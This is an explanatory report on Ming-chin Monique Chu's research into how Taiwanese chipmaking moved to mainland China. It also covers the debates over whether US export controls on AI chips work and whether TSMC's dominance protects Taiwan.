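# Ming-chin Monique Chu's research on the chip industry and the debate over controlling AI computing power

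## What Chu found about Taiwan's chip industry and China

Ming-chin Monique Chu is a political scientist at the University of Southampton who studies how the spread of chipmaking across borders affects national security. She holds a master's and a doctorate in international relations from Cambridge and, according to Budapest Forum's *Ming-chin Monique Chu*, previously held posts at SOAS in London and at Oxford. Her main work is *The East Asian Computer Chip War* (2014), a study of how Taiwanese chipmaking moved to mainland China in the early 2000s and how this affected relations between Taiwan, China and the United States. Routledge published the book in 2013 with a 2014 copyright date, so citations give either year.

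Chu's subject has since become important to artificial intelligence, because the chips that train and run AI models come from the supply chain she described. Factories in Taiwan make most of the best ones. Three current disputes depend partly on how well a government can keep control of such technology: whether US limits on selling AI chips to China work, whether Taiwan's chip industry protects the island from attack, and whether control over computing power could make AI safer. Chu's research is about chips and the security of states, not AI risk, so any conclusions about AI risk drawn from it are inferences.

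### How a chip is made

A chip, or semiconductor, is a small piece of silicon carrying an electronic circuit, and several kinds of company help make one. Engineers first design the circuit with specialised software. Three US-based companies supply more than 85% of that software, according to Mok (2023), *Why is Taiwan successful in holding a key position...*, a Leiden master's thesis that also summarises Chu's book at length. The design then goes to a fab, a factory that prints circuits onto round silicon wafers. The fab makes a mask, a plate bearing the pattern, and uses light to transfer the pattern to the wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Other plants, many of them in Taiwan and mainland China, then test the chips and seal them in packages. Packaging takes a lot of labour and comparatively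 little skill. Taiwan's chip industry started with it, when Texas Instruments approved an assembly plant on the island in 1968.

Some companies, such as Intel, do nearly all of this themselves. Others, such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, own no fab, so they design chips and hire a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Taiwan specialised in foundries. Its two largest, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), already held about two-thirds of the world foundry market when Yang and Hung described the industry in *Taiwan's Dilemma Across the Strait* (2003). According to Mok's figures, by 2022 Taiwanese foundries took 77.6% of world foundry revenue, and TSMC alone had 92% of the capacity for chips below 10 nanometres.

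The figure in nanometres refers to the process node, the generation of technology a fab uses, and a smaller number means more advanced technology. Around 2002, many fabs still used 250 or 180 nanometres, while the leading edge, meaning the newest node in volume production, was 130. The industry also ranked fabs by wafer width. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so it yields many more chips, but it needs new machines and a building with higher ceilings. Taiwan's government would set different legal rules for the two sizes.

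### One case and 160 rounds of interviews

Chu used a single case to study how the globalisation of a strategic industry affects security between states. In *Impact of globalization on security*, she says her evidence comes from secondary data and over 160 rounds of interviews with policymakers and people inside the industry. She defines security broadly, including economic and technological security as well as defence, and she doesn't limit either the sources of threats or those harmed by them to states.

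Interviews suit this subject because much of the migration broke or skirted Taiwanese law, and official statistics missed much of it. Approved Taiwanese investment in Chinese electronic parts, a category broader than chips, grew from around US$500 million in 2000 to US$2 billion in 2007. Chu's interviews led her to think the official figures were too low, since much of the money had gone "through many hands and places to skirt Taipei's regulations".

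People who arranged a transfer can confirm that it happened and explain how and why, but they are much less reliable about its size. An executive under investigation has a strong motive to understate it, and a defence official who wants tighter rules has some motive to overstate it. A single case also can't show what China would have built without Taiwan, because there is nothing to compare it with. Chu opens her chapter on the migration by quoting a speaker who doubted that China would otherwise have had much of a chip industry, but that opinion can't be tested. Chu herself concludes, more mildly, that the migration was significant in boosting a chronically weak Chinese sector. The evidence supports this if "significant" means that Taiwanese help mattered, but it doesn't show how much.

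### Why firms moved, and what the law allowed

Chipmaking can move because its stages can happen in separate places and chips are light enough to ship cheaply across the world. Design had become more automated and more complex, which led companies to look abroad for skilled engineers. In Mok's summary, Chu found that China's main attractions were its market and its supply of engineers and technicians. Subsidies, tax breaks, better infrastructure and lower costs were secondary, as were political motives, including a desire to contribute to China's rise.

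Yang and Hung's figures show why Taiwanese chipmakers were drawn to China. Building a fab in Shanghai cost 35% less than in Taiwan, and water cost 60% less. China's market for consumer-electronics chips reached $7.1 billion in 2001, and imports supplied more than 90% of it. Morris Chang, TSMC's chairman, argued that a foundry had to make wafers in China to enter that market.

From 1996, under the slogan "no haste, be patient", Taipei capped any single investment in China at US$50 million and barred Taiwanese firms from making chips there. The government reconsidered these limits after a recession, 5% unemployment and entry into the World Trade Organization. Tsai Ing-wen, who then ran the cabinet's office for mainland affairs and later became president, compared the two big foundries to tigers that would eat the rabbits in China and then come home to eat the rabbits in Taiwan. Nearly 1,000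 people joined a protest march led by an engineers' association.

In March 2002 Premier Yu Shyi-kun allowed firms to move three 8-inch fabs to China by 2005. A firm qualified only once its 12-inch production in Taiwan was running in volume. The policy was meant to let older equipment go to China while keeping the newest in Taiwan, so that Taiwan stayed at least five years ahead. US restrictions on selling China equipment for chips finer than 250 nanometres also limited China's access to newer technology.

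In April 2002 the cabinet tried to pass a law that would stop high-tech staff from taking jobs with Chinese companies, and most of Taiwan's IT companies objected strongly.

### How the know-how travelled

Chu (2008), in *Controlling the Uncontrollable*, had already examined how firms violated these regulations and, as the title suggests, found the industry hard to control. Mok describes the several routes the book identifies by which technology reached China. Most commonly, a firm lawfully got permission for an older fab and passed mature technology to its own subsidiary. Some firms got permission for low-end work and later moved into production that Taipei forbade. Others bought second-hand machines on the world market and learned from Taiwanese engineers how to run them. Chinese companies that had started out with Taiwanese money or staff grew strong enough to obtain better technology from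 American, Japanese or European partners, at which point Taiwan's rules no longer applied.

The ownership of chip companies was easy to obscure. Two new Shanghai foundries, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Grace Semiconductor, incorporated in the Cayman Islands in 2000. Grace's founders were the son of a Taiwanese industrialist and the son of China's president, Jiang Zemin. Co-founders of Realtek, a Taiwanese chip design firm, helped start another in the mainland city of Zhuhai, which Realtek's vice-president described as investment in a "personal capacity".

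By Chu's count, more than 1,200 Taiwanese engineers and executives were working for chip firms in China by 2005. About 650 were at SMIC, 200 at HeJian, a Suzhou foundry, and 100, roughly one in twelve of the total, at TSMC's own plant in Shanghai. They helped train some 13,000 local engineers and technicians. Mok, drawing partly on the political economist Douglas Fuller, likewise finds that China gained most from experienced engineers who left the big Taiwanese firms to set up new foundries, and less from the big firms' own fabs.

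Output figures look less dramatic. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) estimated that foreign chipmakers' fabs in China produced around $1 billion worth of chips in 2008, out of $227 billion worldwide, and found that domestic firms had made over 80% of China's chips on average since 2003. But the commission counted only two foreign firms with fabs in China at the end of 2007. TSMC was presumably one, so the commission must have counted at least two of SMIC, HeJian and Grace as domestic, although they had hundreds of Taiwanese staff between them. Statistics sorted by ownership therefore leave out most of what Chu was describing, but they do show that the Chinese industry Taiwan was contributing to was still small.

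### UMC and HeJian

HeJian illustrates what happened once Taiwan tried to enforce its rules. Former UMC employees founded the company in 2001. Adams and Wehrfritz (2005) reported in *Taiwan shows how hard it is to control sales to China* that UMC's chairman, Robert Tsao, admitted coaching the start-up in the hope of buying it someday. UMC did not have the official approval required for such help. HeJian's 8-inch fab in Suzhou later reached a capacity of 41,000 wafers a month, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Chinese foundry for sale*.

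Prosecutors raided UMC in early 2005. By March they had named 25 defendants, and they suspected UMC of illegal investment, technology transfer and exchanges of engineers (Taipei Times, 2005). Tsao replied with a half-page newspaper advertisement, announcing that HeJian would give UMC a 15% stake in return for "past assistance". The Taipei Times (2005) reported that the stake was worth more than US$110 million. According to Design & Reuse's *UMC chairman denies doing wrong in letter to Taiwan prosecutor*, Tsao also wrote to the prosecutor, arguing that HeJian's founders had already decided to go to China when he offered guidance, that a stronger HeJian would curb SMIC, and that UMC might acquire HeJian after Taiwan relaxed its rules.

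In January 2006 prosecutors indicted Tsao and his vice-chairman, John Hsuan, for breach of trust and violating the accounting law by allegedly hiding the investment from shareholders. Both men resigned that day. The Taipei Times (2006) reported that prosecutors also had lists of orders UMC had offered to HeJian, and what they regarded as evidence that core technology had gone to HeJian too. UMC (2006) called the indictment "of a purely political nature". In February the economics ministry fined the company NT$5 million, about US$155,000 according to the Taipei Times (2006). The fine was roughly one seven-hundredth of the value of the promised stake. The Taipei Times (2002) had reported that the economics minister proposed a maximum fine of NT$25 million, with prison for those who refused to withdraw. Even that maximum would have been less than 1% of the stake's value.

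The High Court also ruled against the government, finding Tsao and Hsuan not guilty in a retrial (Shen, *Former UMC execs found not guilty in Hejian case retrial*). In 2011 the same ministry let UMC take 35.7% of HeJian's holding company, including a 15.3% stake in trust (UMC, 2011). A year later it approved the purchase of another 51.85% for $157 million. By then Taiwan had a president who favoured closer ties with Beijing, as IndustryWeek's *Taiwan's UMC to Buy Majority Stake in Chinese Firm* (2012) noted. Given the acquittals, the prosecutors' claim that technology was stolen should not be treated as proven. Tsao's own admission is enough to support Chu's argument, since engineers left, UMC guided them, and a foundry was working in Suzhou years before Taipei approved the connection.

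SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, grew up in Taiwan and had worked for Texas Instruments. He recruited at least 100 engineers from TSMC. The ministry fined two Taiwanese venture capital firms NT$1 million each for investing in SMIC, the Taipei Times (2003) reported. Two years later it fined Chang NT$5 million and told him to withdraw his money within six months. Chang answered that he was a US citizen, according to the Taipei Times (2005). A Taipei court threw out the penalty in 2007, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Taiwan government loses suit against SMIC exec* (2007).

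A private lawsuit hurt SMIC far more, though the money came years after the engineers had moved. TSMC sued in California for misappropriation of trade secrets, and under the settlement TSMC (2009) announced, SMIC agreed to pay $200 million, more than 1,200 times Chang's fine. SMIC also gave TSMC about 8% of its shares, according to the terms in Design & Reuse.

Mok argues that Chu's market-based explanation doesn't settle why Taiwan let this happen, because it neglects the industry's place in Taiwan's security strategy and the state's apparent passivity. This criticism seems fair, and Yang and Hung fill part of the gap. They describe a newly elected president who faced a hostile legislature, a shrinking economy and a split in his own party over the ban. According to Mok, Fuller gives a deeper explanation. Taiwan had built its chip industry through techno-globalism, developing technology across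 borders wherever that worked best, but it did so to serve techno-nationalism, the view that a state should hold key technologies at home. The government was badly placed to cut foreign links because it had grown rich on them. None of this changes Chu's findings about the flows themselves.

### Four consequences for security

Chu first names economic insecurity, which for Taiwan meant the fear that jobs, capital and eventually the whole cluster of firms would follow the foundries to China. One estimate from 2002 was that Taiwan would lose 17,000 jobs by 2005. Individual workers may well have been hurt, but Taiwan's 2022 market share shows that the foundry industry did not leave.

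Her next concern is that a stronger Chinese chip sector helps modernise the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and so shifts the balance of power towards Beijing. This assumes that civilian chipmaking is useful to the military, which is well supported. ISDP's *From Military Dominance to Military-Civil Fusion* describes an industry that the military dominated under Mao and that civilian firms led from the mid-1990s, when the PLA became a demanding customer. Military modernisation came to depend on civilian advances in the same years that Taiwanese engineers were moving to Shanghai and Suzhou. The timing fits Chu's argument, but it does not show how much Taiwanese involvement contributed to the PLA's progress.

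Chu also writes of technological insecurity, which covers both the narrowing gap between China and its rivals and the threat of "chipping". Chipping is an attack through a hardware Trojan, a hidden change to a chip that lets an outsider spy on it or disable it. A buyer who does not control the design and the fab has to trust those who do, because a modern chip is too complex for anyone to check every part. Another risk is denial of supply, because a country that relies on foreign fabs for critical chips could be cut off in a crisis.

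Several of the four consequences are fears about what might happen, and Chu words them that way, writing of the "prospect" of chipping and of "fear" over supply. Interviews with officials are excellent evidence that officials were afraid, but they cannot establish that anyone planted a Trojan in a chip. Reading all four consequences as things that had already happened by 2013 would overstate her case.

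### From Taiwan to the PLA

A decade later Chu made a firmer claim than in her book, where she had described only a prospect. In *China's defence semiconductor industrial base in an age of globalisation* (Chu 2024), an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* first published online in February 2023, she traces a flow of resources from Taiwan to Chinese counterparts with links to the PLA. She argues that the flow has improved the PLA's capabilities, "including for Trojan Horse attacks", and has affected security between the US, China and Taiwan. Her claim is about capability, and showing that an attack had taken place would require separate evidence.

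The Jamestown Foundation's *Star Hostage* uses a database of careers to show a similar movement of people between TSMC's fabs in China and leading Chinese chip firms, some of which are under US sanctions for breaking export controls or providing technology to the PLA. This supports the link between the companies' workforces, but it is much harder to find out whether a given engineer's knowledge ended up in a weapon.

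Staff also kept moving to China after the rules that Chu studied ended. CNAS (2022) cites a Taiwanese magazine's 2019 report that more than 3,000 chip engineers had left for mainland companies, nearly a tenth of the roughly 30,000 in research and development. Chu's figure of 1,200 is not strictly comparable because it counted people working in China in a single year. More recently, Taiwan's investigators accused SMIC of hiring engineers through a subsidiary that posed as a Samoan firm, according to Fidelity's *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*.

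Chu's current project compares economic statecraft, the use of economic tools such as subsidies and export controls for strategic ends, in the US, China and Taiwan. She asks what drives each government, how its measures work at home and abroad, and what makes them more or less effective. According to the University of Southampton's *Dr Ming-chin Monique Chu*, the Chiang Ching-kuo Foundation is supporting the work with €78,000 from July 2025 to June 2028. As of August 2026, the University of Southampton's project page, *Economic Statecraft and Semiconductor Supply Chain Vulnerability*, listed no publications.

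## Whether US export controls on AI chips work

Taiwan's rules were meant to stop Taiwanese companies from building up China's chip industry. Since 2022 the United States has tried to do something broader, which is to limit China's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. It uses export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers or require a license for it. The debate over whether this works is mostly about how many chips reach Chinese users anyway and whether the shortage is pushing China to make its own.

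### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It set the limit at about the level of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules a year later, and in December 2024 Washington added high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that leading AI chips need. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, after which Beijing restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. BIS's *Revision to License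 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips, provided they were already on sale in the United States and the exporter met further conditions. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

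CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with a Chinese parent anywhere in the world, as BIS confirmed in May 2026. Chinese firms could generally still rent chips that non-Chinese companies owned abroad. The November 2026 rule closes much of that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold, given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), works out at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the buyer is headquartered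 in the US. Press reports date the rule differently because BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November and filed it for public inspection on the 16th. It was published and took effect on the 19th.

### A shortage or a protected market

Chris McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls are working. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to work on technology at the State Department, thinks the US has a clear lead only in compute, while China matches or beats it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. In late 2025 Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. If both companies follow their published plans, Nvidia's best chip will be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027.

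Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. McGuire tested this strategy by assuming Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Huawei would still produce only 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2027. By contrast, selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, makes a similar argument, citing an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's 2026 output would be 1 to 2% of America's.

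Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang lobbied President Trump for looser controls, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help hold back their Chinese rivals, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Huang had a commercial interest, but others without one make the same argument. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, points out that Huawei and smaller Chinese designers used to struggle against Nvidia because its customers had built their software around its chips. The controls give those designers customers they couldn't win with subsidies. Chinese firms had expressed interest in nearly $70 billion worth of Nvidia chips, although these weren't orders. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's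 Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis applies the same reasoning to rented chips. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) favour some controls but argue that renting chips to Chinese AI developers had advantages for the US, because American companies earned the profits, Washington could watch the developers and cut them off almost at once, and China had slightly less reason to use its own chips.

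The weak point in this position is that Beijing also protects Huawei's home market. It restricted the H20 just after Washington allowed its sale again, and few H200s have reached China in the year since Washington permitted them. McGuire thinks Beijing refused the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. If Beijing was instead following a settled policy of favouring Chinese suppliers, Huawei would have much of its protected market whatever Washington did.

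### Chu's view in 2022

Chu's fullest public comments on the subject come from a March 2022 round-table, which Lin transcribed for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES in *Political economists' views over Russia-Ukraine crisis, China and semiconductors (Part 2)*. Chu described a constant push and pull between techno-nationalism and techno-globalism, and said techno-globalism had been "the dominating force over the past decades". Because companies seek profit, she said, each board would decide for itself whether a government's incentives were worth accepting.

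Asked whether the US could stop China from developing its own chips, Chu called export control "one important external factor" but spoke at greater length about China's own problems. She said managers had misused state money, and cited the collapse of two heavily backed companies, Wuhan Hongxin and Tsinghua Unigroup. China was also short of engineers, and by one account from 2019, its whole chip sector spent less on research than Intel did. She also saw opportunities for China in foreign companies' interest in its market. The Dutch equipment maker ASML was keen to sell there, and American investors and chip firms had joined 58 Chinese chip deals between 2017 and 2020, more than double the number in the previous four years.

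Chu said this seven months before the October 2022 rules, when the controls were narrower and covered equipment and named companies such as Huawei, so her remarks shouldn't be read as a verdict on the present controls. Still, they complicate both positions. If firms follow profit, chips will tend to reach Chinese buyers. And if China was going to lag anyway because of wasted money and scarce engineers, McGuire's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia overstates how much of the gap the controls caused.

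### How many chips get through

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of computing, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing speed of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One method added up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for undetected cases, which gave the equivalent of 530,000 H100s. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each sold, which gave 700,000. Both methods rely on journalism and on guesses about what journalists missed, so their similar results are weaker confirmation than independent estimates would be. Epoch AI says investigators may have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the diverted chips.

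Court records give a firmer but much smaller number. In the largest case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million of it to China.

The highest published figure comes from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues put the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supported this in December with customs data. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China, but that gap alone proves little, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. The prices are better evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues count at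 least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026.

The two estimates can be roughly compared. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the SemiAnalysis figure at about one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips comes to just under half a gigawatt, and the top of its range comes to 1.1 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis made its count almost a year later, and $11 billion would buy some 350,000 more chips at the prices in the Supermicro case. Even allowing for those chips, the SemiAnalysis figure is well above Epoch AI's central estimate, though not implausible.

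Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. These figures include power for the computing hardware but not for its cooling. If SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling, the comparable number is nearer 1.1 or 1.2 gigawatts. Either way, the restricted chips in China would draw about as much power as the world's largest AI site, or somewhat more. They would be less useful, because they are scattered among many owners and some are old models that do less computing per watt.

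Rented chips come on top of this. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

The controls have leaked badly, but they have still left China with less AI compute than it would otherwise have. Customs records summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China. Revenue and compute aren't the same measure, but the comparison suggests that China would have bought a good deal more if it could.

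Enforcement may now be tightening. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries after the November rule, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. But the rule may not last, because it depends on which department prevails in a dispute within the government. BIS said in its own announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of obstructing action for months.

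### Where Taiwan's experience applies

Chu studied flows of know-how, staff and capital rather than chips. A smuggled chip provides a fixed amount of computing power and is outdated within a few years, whereas the engineers who left Taiwan trained local staff, who could go on to run other fabs. Her findings therefore bear more directly on controls over chipmaking equipment and talent than on limits on chip sales.

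Equipment has been easier to control than people were, at least at the leading edge. Only ASML sells the most advanced machines, and engineers can't take them across a border as they can their expertise. Epoch AI expects the restrictions to keep SMIC from making chips denser than a 5-nanometre equivalent until at least the end of the decade. Companies have eagerly sold what the rules still allow, as Chu's account of profit-seeking firms would predict. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose 93% in the third quarter of 2023, to $8.75 billion, according to the Economics Observatory. Foreign factories have also helped Huawei directly. McGuire notes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million silicon dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024.

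Under the November rule, an exporter has to know who ultimately owns its customer, but Chu's history is full of companies whose ownership was hard to determine. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, raises the same difficulty. Grunewald cites reports that most of Megaspeed's directors were based in China, and that its customer Alibaba lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Nvidia initially couldn't find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips but later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the ownership test treats companies like Megaspeed as Singaporean, it will miss many buyers with similar ties to China.

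### Whether China is catching up

At the 2022 round-table, Chu said that China wouldn't catch up "anytime soon" and put the prospect at "zero." Two years later, on a Cambridge panel, she said China faced an uphill battle for self-reliance, according to *China and the global semiconductor industry*, a summary from Jesus College, Cambridge. Douglas Fuller, who spoke on the same panel, emphasised China's progress instead. He judged its chip policy quite successful because it could now produce 5-nanometre chips despite the controls.

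Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 allow a test of both.

| 2026 | China | Nvidia and TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million (SMIC's best process in mass production) | 224 million (TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chip) |
| Peak speed of the chip, in quadrillion operations per second | 2 (Huawei Ascend 950) | 13.5 (Nvidia B300) |
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million (Huawei) | 5.9 million (Nvidia) |
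| Total output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output is thus less than 4% of Nvidia's. Fuller's 5-nanometre example looks a little generous, since Epoch AI calls SMIC's best process a 7-nanometre one and places it in a 5-to-7-nanometre class. Node names are imprecise, so transistor density is more informative. SMIC's density is half of TSMC's, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay about the same through 2030.

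Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is harder to judge from outside, but Huawei's designs provide some evidence. Its 2025 chip used two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. Defects are spread roughly evenly across a wafer, so the chance that a piece has none falls exponentially with its area. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of the larger pieces would work and 45% of the smaller ones. Epoch AI infers that Huawei accepted smaller pieces because it now depends more on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

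In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000. Much of that output relied on TSMC's silicon and South Korean memory, and Epoch AI projects that Huawei will use up its foreign stockpile during 2026. It estimates that about two-thirds of this year's chips use memory that Chinese companies could supply. This is real progress towards self-reliance, but three-quarters of those chips use a slower kind of memory. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

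Chu's forecast has held for almost five years, but it was hard to prove wrong, since "anytime soon" has no date and no run of results could show that the chance was zero. Fuller was answering a different question, because a country's industrial policy can succeed in moving it from old technology to chips useful for AI while the leaders stay just as far ahead. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular AI models and are beginning to train them.

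The forecast mostly fits Chu's earlier finding that Taiwanese migration strengthened China's chip sector. The migrants mainly brought mature technology to an industry that started from very little. That could raise China's level a long way without bringing it to the leading edge, which was also advancing. But there is some tension between the forecast and the finding, because Chu listed a shortage of engineers among China's hurdles, while her research describes Chinese foundries overcoming it by hiring from Taiwan. Her evidence supports a forecast of slow progress better than a forecast of "zero".

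It is harder to tell whether the controls sped any of this up. Chinese officials told Chu in 2004 that they wanted more home-made chips, and in 2015 Beijing set a target of 70% for 2025. But Chu said in a 2024 talk that China reinforced its policy of replacing imports in 2022 in response to the American controls. The state's third chip fund, at $47.1 billion, was larger than the first two combined. Most likely, limits on chip sales send customers and money to Huawei, while limits on equipment and memory restrict what it can make with them. The second effect has been much larger so far, so the protected-market argument is more convincing against chip controls alone than against the whole package.

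### What would settle it

Independent counts of the chips in data centres, especially in Southeast Asia, would be the best evidence of whether the controls work. Without those counts, customs data offer a partial test. If the November rule works, shipments of very expensive servers from Malaysia and Indonesia to China should fall during 2027 without shifting to other countries, and Chinese AI developers should lose much of the compute they rent abroad.

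The argument over self-reliance should become clearer once Huawei has used up its foreign parts. If Huawei made several times Epoch AI's forecast of 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028, using Chinese silicon and Chinese memory, the people who warned of a protected market would have a strong case, and Chu's "zero" would look wrong. If Beijing let H200s in freely and Chinese companies then dropped Huawei for Nvidia, that would suggest Huawei had kept its customers because of the shortage.

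## Whether TSMC protects Taiwan

China struggles to make advanced chips and the United States makes few of its own, so both still need Taiwan. The silicon shield is the claim that this dependence deters China from attacking the island and gives other countries a reason to defend it. The journalist Craig Addison coined the phrase around 2000 and used it as a book title. According to Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, Addison based his argument on Taiwan's strength in computer hardware generally. People who use the phrase now usually mean TSMC.

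### TSMC's share of the market

TSMC took a record 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan. Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

Those shares cover old and new technology together. The 92% share below 10 nanometres is more relevant, but it is a few years old, and that category now includes chips that are no longer the most advanced. At 2 nanometres, the current leading edge, Intel and Samsung both had products on the market in early 2026, some months before TSMC's customers were due to, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC is therefore no longer the only company at the leading edge, but an earlier launch is little indication of how many chips a company makes. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan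 Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC said 2-nanometre chips made up 3% of its wafer revenue, or around $1 billion, before the main increase in production had begun.

TSMC's share is larger for AI chips. It makes Nvidia's chips, which account for 96% of Nvidia and Huawei's combined computing power in Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. Google and Amazon also rely on TSMC. Including smaller Chinese designers would lower the figure slightly, but TSMC's chips probably provide around 95% of the world's new AI computing power.

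AI chips also need advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technique, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

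### What people disagree about

Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real* divides the case for the shield into the claim that China would hold back to protect its own chip supply and the claim that the US and others might fight to protect theirs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" and cause economic turmoil on both sides, the Taipei Times reported. Liu cites studies in which a major disruption in Taiwan raises US prices for logic chips by more than 50%, and notes that TSMC makes chips for the F-35 fighter.

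In 2024, Wu Jieh-min, a sociologist at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, proposed a "Silicon Shield 2.0". Addison's shield depends on Taiwan being hard to replace, whereas Wu wants Taiwan to tie itself more closely into production in friendly countries. Wu regards TSMC's investments in Arizona, Japan and Germany as extensions of Taiwan's influence, so on this view a fab abroad makes the island safer. But the Arizona fab gives Americans a stake in the island only for as long as it needs Taiwanese research, engineers and suppliers. Wu replies in the Taipei Times that moving chipmaking to the US is slow and costly, and that the world will go on relying on Taiwan in the meantime.

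Wu also concedes to the sceptics that Beijing might be tempted to seize Taiwan's fabs, or might attack for reasons unrelated to chips. The historian Chris Miller, in *Chip War* (2022), called President Tsai Ing-wen's description of the industry as a silicon shield highly optimistic. He accepts that chips make Washington take Taiwan's defence more seriously, but points out that concentrating chip production in Taiwan endangers the world economy if China attacks anyway.

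In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed a way to make seizing Taiwan's chip industry less tempting. They doubted that the US could still be sure of defeating an invasion without unacceptable losses. They argued that Taiwan should therefore threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded, so that Beijing would not gain the industry and would lose its own chip supply. Chen Ming-tong, who then ran Taiwan's National Security Bureau, answered in 2022 that destroying the fabs would be unnecessary, because TSMC couldn't keep producing without foreign equipment and components such as ASML's machines. The threat is also hard to believe, because carrying it out once an invasion had begun would ruin Taiwan's economy and hurt the countries it was asking for help.

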